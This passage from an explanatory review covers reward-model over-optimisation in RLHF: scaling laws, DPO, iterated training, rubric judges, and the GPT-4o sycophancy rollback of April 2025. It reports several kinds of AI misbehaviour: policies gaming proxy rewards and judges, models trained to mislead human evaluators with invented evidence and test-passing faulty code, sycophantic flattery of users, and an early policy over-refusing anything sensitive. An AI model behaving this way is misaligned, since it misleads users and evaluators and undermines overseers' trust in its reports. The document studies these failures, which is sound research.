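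Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and found, most surprisingly, that adding one didn't change the gold score at any given KL. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. This fits the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which training without a penalty was disastrous, if the main benefit of a penalty is to keep the policy from going far past the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, and this seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than an explicit penalty did, though they don't know why.

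Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when compared by proxy score rather than by KL. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score peaked higher.

### Starting again with fresh comparisons

Developers often work in rounds, in which they collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues derived what their formula implies for this. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and each round behaves like a fresh start with the same constants. One round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

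R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The extra gain is b × d × log k. In the illustration with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round has no gain left at d = 7.39, while two rounds over the same distance would gain 2.56. New reward models don't reduce the losses already included in a, such as those from noise. The formula must also fail at some point, because it predicts that the gain grows without limit as rounds get shorter.

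Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds without those assumptions. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and even smaller proxies, and ran four rounds, labelling 1,000 instructions in each. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the proxies came closer to the gold model. For most variants the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

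Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so it is too optimistic to assume that each round gives them a fresh start.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

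In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, developers skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The method rests on a fact about the RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises it gives every answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Turning this round gives the reward in terms of the policy:

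reward = β × log(optimised probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when developers compare two answers to the same prompt. They can therefore put this "implicit reward" into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjust the policy until it ranks the preferred answers higher. A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation occurs even when there is no proxy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. In place of human readers, GPT-4 chose between the model's summary and one from the dataset for each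 of 256 held-out posts.

Performance rose and then fell as the permitted KL increased. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL kept growing. Training had not yet repeated any comparisons at that point, so repetition can't be the cause. Performance fell most in the smallest model. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, whose loss targets a fixed margin between the two answers instead of rewarding ever larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar declines with a different model and dataset (Gemma2-2b, trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers).

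The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which may be too large to tell the two formulas apart. The results support measuring optimisation by d more than they support the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

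An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relation between the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking comparisons and the quality of the policy's summaries. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so the policies must have been exploiting more than length.

Their explanation is that the comparisons leave too much undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss depends only on the ratio between their new probabilities and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives A and B 50% each is therefore optimal, but so is one that gives them 1% each and gives 98% to C, an answer that nobody has judged. The same thing can happen with real datasets, because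 they cover a tiny part of all possible text. In a toy example, a small network made three choices in a row and learned from a single comparison, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. The example deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data. It shows that the loss permits this drift, but it doesn't measure how much of the decline in the summaries came from it.

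### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raise the peak, but they had no clean rule for how much. Aouad and colleagues derived one from the selection model mentioned earlier, in which each answer's quality is an independent normal draw, here with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. However cleverly the developer uses the data,

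gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit only slightly. With p = 0.001 and σ = 1, the limit is 3.58 for 300,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raises it by about 5%, to 3.77.

The proof limits the gain in two separate ways and takes the smaller limit. To get the one from K, it uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f,

average of f under the optimised policy ≤ KL + log(average of exp(f) under the starting policy)

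Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's quality exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without knowing quality, so the logarithm on the right is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or √2 × σ × d. The bound is therefore linear in d, like the first term in the formulas of Gao and colleagues.

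The data limit the expected gain because M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, and on average no more than 2pM of these suit the prompt. The developer has no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives no expected gain. The developer can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM suitable answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

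Aouad and colleagues also proved that a developer can come close to the bound by concentrating the comparisons on about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. When both K and the amount of relevant data are large, this method comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound. The same holds if the labels contain random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model, though the method may need more data.

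The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached when choosing from n answers, for any n up to 8,192.

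For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in √M explained 80% and a line in M only 57%, so returns clearly diminish more sharply than either of those lines implies. The evidence for taking the square root of log M is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong according to the gold model, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They have not yet tested the law on human preferences or on a policy whose weights change.

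They advise letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so this means increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify ten times as many samples, which raises K by about 2.3 nats.

The rule doesn't give developers a number for K, because the overlap p is a stylised quantity they can't look up and the theorem leaves constant factors open. The model also doesn't include a decline. Its ideal proxy is the expected quality of each answer given the data, and optimising that proxy further never lowers expected quality, though the gain stops growing. Over-optimisation occurs only because real proxies are worse than the ideal one. The fits test the height of the peak but not its location, which developers need to know to choose K. The law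 is most useful for planning how much data to buy, and developers still have to measure where the turning point is.

### What a stand-in judge cannot show

These experiments measure how far a policy drifts from what the gold model prefers. Gao and colleagues note a second gap, between the labels that raters give and what people want. For example, raters may choose answers that only appear to do what they asked. The synthetic setup leaves this gap out because it treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition.

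One of their sample prompts illustrates the problem. It is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's favourite among 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 it was an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and this received 0.55, more than the sponge. By the gold score, then, heavy optimisation produced the best answer of all. Most people would say that it replaced the right answer with a wrong one. (Gao and colleagues note that single questions follow the trend much less cleanly than averages do.)

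Errors that the proxy and the gold model share are harder to notice. If both overrate confident prose, a policy that learns to write more confidently will score higher on both, and the change will look like an improvement. The gold score would then peak later than human ratings would. This danger is greatest when the two models come from the same family. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer.

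Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, faced this difficulty with creative writing. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, then used these judges as the reward for training policies. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and others gave only a verdict.

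The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, the judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with higher peak ratings from the gold model. This is a problem for anyone who selects a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also goes against the tentative suggestion from Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust, although the two kinds of judge differed in training as well as format.

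But the gold model was a Qwen3 model that gave only verdicts, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility and could not rule it out. A larger Qwen3 judge preferred the stories from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is no better than chance. In one of the settings with high gold ratings, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time is unlikely to notice this repetition, but a person reading twenty would notice it immediately. The 79% agreement doesn't reflect it either, because it was measured on stories that people wrote before any optimisation.

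A stand-in can match human raters closely and still miss over-optimisation. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated raters from language models and checked them against people. A single GPT-4 judge agreed with human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (66%). But it was more consistent than a group of people, and training on its labels gave qualitatively different over-optimisation results from training on human feedback. To imitate the human pattern, Dubois and colleagues used 13 simulated raters with different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the labels at random.

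Noise of this kind isn't always required for a decline, because Gao and colleagues found one with perfectly consistent labels. Still, the comparison shows that the amount of over-optimisation in a simulation depends on how the simulated raters make mistakes, and a single agreement rate gives little information about that. Simulated raters are more reliable for comparing training methods. Dubois and colleagues ranked methods once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

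## Evidence from human raters and a released chatbot

Two years before Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation with a gold model, another team at OpenAI measured it with human raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised several policies against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, each with a different KL penalty, so that some stayed close to the starting policy while others moved far from it. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with a fixed standard, the short summaries that the posts' writers had supplied.

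A little optimisation produced better summaries. With more, the raters' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, so people liked higher-scoring summaries less. OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the best summaries scored about as high as the 99th percentile of the writers' own. Beyond roughly that score, further optimisation made the summaries worse.

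At a KL divergence of 250 nats, the summaries were long, poor and full of oddities, though they still conveyed the gist of the post. In an example from the blog post, a man of 28 asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary, which any rater would quickly reject, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends in swearing.

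The reward model had been trained on little such text. Of its roughly 47,000 training comparisons, only about 2,600 included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy with a newer reward model, which had been trained on more comparisons of optimised summaries, and this policy ended 14 nats from its starting point. Raters preferred its summaries to the writers' own about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. Human raters therefore confirmed both the early gain and the later decline.

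The results also confirm that a worse proxy fails sooner. The researchers tried best-of-n with ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

The experiment covers one task and a small reward model from 2020, so its numbers are a poor guide to where a current chatbot would peak. It does show that the decline is not an artefact of using a gold model. Human ratings are expensive, so newer work often returns to stand-ins. For example, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports experiments with a gold reward model and a further check with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, in its place.

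### Two reward models from one set of comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried a cheaper check. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised policies against the first reward model and used the second only to score the results.

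The two scores agreed early in training, when both rose roughly linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that changing the policy by a small amount δ changes the reward in proportion to δ but the KL divergence in proportion to δ², so the change in reward is proportional to d. After about 150,000 training samples, the first reward model began to rate the policy more highly than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

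This method detects errors that come from the particular comparisons each reward model was trained on, so it is close to an ordinary test for overfitting. It can't detect errors that the two reward models share, and Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason. The point where the two scores separate is also different from the turning point. The second score may still be rising when it starts to lag behind the first, and true quality may already have peaked if both reward models have the same flaw.

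They therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training. The answers improved significantly, but not in line with the reward models' predictions. Much of the mismatch arose because the policy's answers had drifted away from the kind the reward models were trained on. New comparisons helped, but the crowdworkers' choices became harder to predict as the answers improved. A reward model trained on all the data predicted those choices correctly 74% of the time for answers from the earliest models and 67% of the time for answers from the latest.

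Anthropic's researchers had already seen over-optimisation without running a special test for it. Earlier in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of two replies, so the comparisons showed which replies to avoid but contained few good replies to harmful requests, and a flat refusal scored very well. The policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the comparisons, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range for helpfulness. Training on more requests for help partly fixed the problem.

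### When the raters are wrong

These results treat the raters' judgement as the truth, but there were early signs that it isn't. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a forerunner of the summarisation study, describes policies that learned to copy whole sentences from the text they were summarising. Raters liked the results very much, possibly because they relied on simple rules of thumb. OpenAI later reported that those raters had often given high marks to summaries the researchers thought average. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely and got them to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). But these summaries were easy to judge, because a Reddit post is short and anyone can check a summary against it.

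*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used harder tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose one of two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

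The models had 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators judged their outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

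| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

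Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Random guessing between two options would give an error rate of 50%, and the evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than that.

Evaluators tried at least as hard after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One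 such program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but usually failed an evaluator's first test.

The training had serious problems, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their average length before giving them to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how they sounded. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited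 programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena reward with full passages, a newer Llama model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the proxy score rose. Missing text is therefore the main reason the policy failed to learn the task, but the older model or its lack of written-out reasoning may have contributed to the original fall in accuracy.

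The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, so the measurements in the table still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They show that a policy whose reward has almost no connection with correctness can fool people, but they are now much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a policy. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real raters often lack information too. That is true of many raters, but the paper doesn't mention the truncation, and a developer who noticed it would normally fix it.

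### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk. They distinguish between feedback from paid annotators, which the standard method uses, and feedback from users, and they accept that optimising for user feedback has already caused problems in products. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

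OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included other changes, such as to the use of memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

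Lambert puts it more strongly in *Lecture 9*, saying that the user signal overpowered the others. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to move. That is plausible, but OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment, and neither of its accounts includes a comparison with a version trained without the new signal. OpenAI made several changes at once, so without that comparison nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

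OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time and was researching related problems, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

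The A/B test used new people, but it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of ratings. If users reward flattery in the moment, a trial that counts their immediate reactions will favour a flattering model. A developer who grades new answers with the reward model used in training has a similar problem, except that the shared flaw is in the reward model rather than in people. By the Sunday after the release, two days of wider use had made the problem clear. OpenAI first changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) and then restored the previous version of the model.

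OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. One critic, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, objected that the company had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and argued that they should be used only for assessment. That would preserve the ratings as a separate check, but a developer who picks the version with the most thumbs-up is still selecting for user approval.

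Earlier the same month, Meta had entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, where it came second. According to Lambert, Meta had tuned this version for the site's voters, and its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The version that Meta released to the public behaved very differently and later ranked far lower. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap in rank doesn't measure the effect of style alone. Still, people could learn little from the experimental version's high rank about the model they could use.

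## Experiments with AI judges and written rubrics

A thumbs-up or a Chatbot Arena vote records that a user liked an answer, but not why. Developers who want a more specific reward can use a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria for a given prompt. A language model acts as the judge and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is

total weight of the criteria marked as met / total weight of all criteria

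Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Chasing the Tail*. The prompt describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision, and asks for the likely diagnosis. The rubric gives 3 points for naming cavernous sinus thrombosis (a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes), 3 for calling it a medical emergency, 1 for mentioning high-dose antibiotics, and so on, up to a total of 20.

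Researchers expected rubrics to be harder to exploit than ordinary reward models, which can learn to reward length or a confident tone from the comparisons they are trained on. People can read a rubric's criteria, and a confident tone doesn't raise the score unless a criterion rewards it. But a rubric score is still a proxy, because the judge can misapply a criterion and the rubric can leave out something that matters.

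### Telling the best answers apart

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward's accuracy matters most among the best answers, because the ideal RLHF policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the KL penalty weakens. Suppose true quality is spread evenly over the starting policy's answers, and the proxy ranks them correctly except that it reverses the order of the best half. Mild optimisation improves the answers by moving the policy into the better half. Heavy optimisation loses the whole gain, because the policy converges on the answer with the highest proxy score, which is the median answer. A proxy that ranks only the best 10% correctly gets close to the best possible result at moderate KL. Zhang and colleagues assume that equally good answers always get equal scores, which rules out biases such as one towards length.

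Rubrics often give good answers the same score. In the medical example, two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong Google model, both scored 18 out of 20. The researchers showed both answers to GPT-4.1 and had it refine the rubric. One new criterion required the answer to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Under the refined rubric, the two answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical prompts with different rewards. GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. They also tested it on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics.

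| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined on four diverse pairs of strong answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Rubrics helped only after they were refined. In longer training runs, performance peaked early and fell quickly with the unrefined rubrics. It stayed up much longer with the refined ones, though it eventually declined too. The win rates may be inflated because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and acted as the judge, but the HealthBench scores support the same conclusion.

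### When the judge credits criteria wrongly

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the judge makes mistakes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science prompts, with rewards from a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades were not used as rewards. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each domain.

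At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that it marked them as met now but had not done so at the previous checkpoint. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. This measure is cautious because it counts only unanimous rejections.

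Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. The training judge's score kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under the weak judge. The exploitation rate is a share, so it can grow because wrong credits become more common or right ones become rarer. Rarer right credits probably explain some of the rise, since the panel's score improved little late in training.

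HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, also suggest a real loss of quality. Under the weak judge they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, but their scores give 19%). Under the strong judge they reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The fall under the weak judge is small and comes from a single training run, though it continued through most of the later checkpoints.

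The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had gone wrong in each of about 53,000 cases, and sorted the descriptions into three types:

- Partial credit (36%): the criterion asks for antibiotics and imaging, and the judge accepts an answer that mentions only antibiotics.
- Reading between the lines (35%): the criterion requires the answer to call the condition an emergency, and the judge infers this from advice to go to hospital.
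- Loose matching (29%): the criterion requires a particular diagnosis, and the judge accepts a related one or anything on the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often rather than finding new ones.

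The two judges differ less in ordinary accuracy than these results might suggest. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using a score out of 100 that counts passes and fails equally. The strong judge and each member of the panel scored about 80. The weak judge scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. The policy exploited the weak judge more and more while its exploitation of the strong judge stayed level, although their scores differed by about five points.

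In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers and judges, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the harm from a judge's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find one and exploit it repeatedly. In one study they cite, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and the policy still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

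### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's system prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric in front of it. The self-internalisation gap is

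average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to give the same answers without the rubric as it would give with it. Those answers are a good target by the rubric's standard. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt, whereas the policy trained under the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

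Within each run, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or widened again around the middle of training. In all four main runs, the gap's best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop early. For the weak-judge medical runs at all three model sizes, stopping at the gap's best point reduced the panel score by at most 0.13%, while stopping at the training judge's peak reduced it by 0.45% to 1.81%.

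This makes the gap easy to add to the stopping rules that use held-out data. But it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Such a flaw appeared in the medical run with the strong judge, where the gap kept narrowing until the end. The three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers with those of the model before training. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

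On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings for completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but those for factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Overall quality fell roughly twice as much after training with the weak judge as with the better one, so a better judge reduced the problem but did not solve it.

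The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while under 9% depended on the absence of errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. After training, the policy satisfied 43% of the presence criteria, up from 28%, but slightly fewer of the absence criteria than before. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimisation sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out. As answers met more of the presence criteria, they contained more claims, including more false ones, though the share of claims that were false did not rise.

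The judges preferred the original model partly because Mahmoud and colleagues told them to count false claims and to mark down a response that lists many items but gets several wrong. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but no doctors or patients compared the answers. The preference was much weaker on HealthBench questions, where answers grew less and the judges favoured the original model in 57% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

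### What diverging scores can prove

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them every 20 steps on new prompts with different rubrics. In these tests, GPT-4o-mini's grades served as the proxy score and Claude Sonnet 4.6's as the gold score. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so developers might use it for occasional checks but not for every training step.

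For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On the training prompts, GPT-4o-mini eventually gave the policy about 98% of the available weight. The gold score fell further on science questions, dropping about 22 points from its peak to 46% at step 600.

Might the gold judge simply be too strict? Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed bias would shift its curve up or down without bending it. A formula that Gupta and Joshi use for judges' errors extends this argument to judges with fixed error rates. If a judge wrongly passes a share p of unmet criteria and wrongly fails a share q of met ones, its score is

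p + (1 − p − q) × true share of criteria met

As long as p and q stay fixed and add up to less than 1, the score moves in the same direction as the true value. Two such judges can give very different scores, but one score can't rise while the other falls.

If the error rates change with the policy, the training and gold judges' score curves can diverge. Suppose the training judge wrongly passes 30% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 5% of met ones. If the policy truly meets 40% of the criteria, the judge gives it 56%. Over-optimisation occurs if the policy then learns tricks that raise the wrongful-pass rate to 60%, so that its score rises to 72% while the true share falls to 35%. But a change in the gold judge's error rate could produce similar curves. A gold judge that never passes an unmet criterion but wrongly fails 5% of met ones would give the first policy 38%. If the policy's style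 changed so that this judge wrongly failed 25% of met criteria, the score would drop to 34% even if the true share had risen to 45%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the diverging curves alone can't exclude this, so they also looked at individual criteria and at the answers. At step 600, the training judge passed 42% of medical criteria that the gold judge failed, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. This could mean that the training judge had become too generous or that the gold judge had become too harsh. The answers are better evidence, because late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

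A gold judge can also give scores that are too high. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges produced answers that fooled the gold judge as well.

### Dropping some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues suspected that a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts too reliably. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy a "well-organized" criterion on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are judged on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Testing always uses the full rubric.

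Dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Its peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit came from a slower decline. The science score still fell by 16 points from its peak. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because too few criteria were left to cover what matters.

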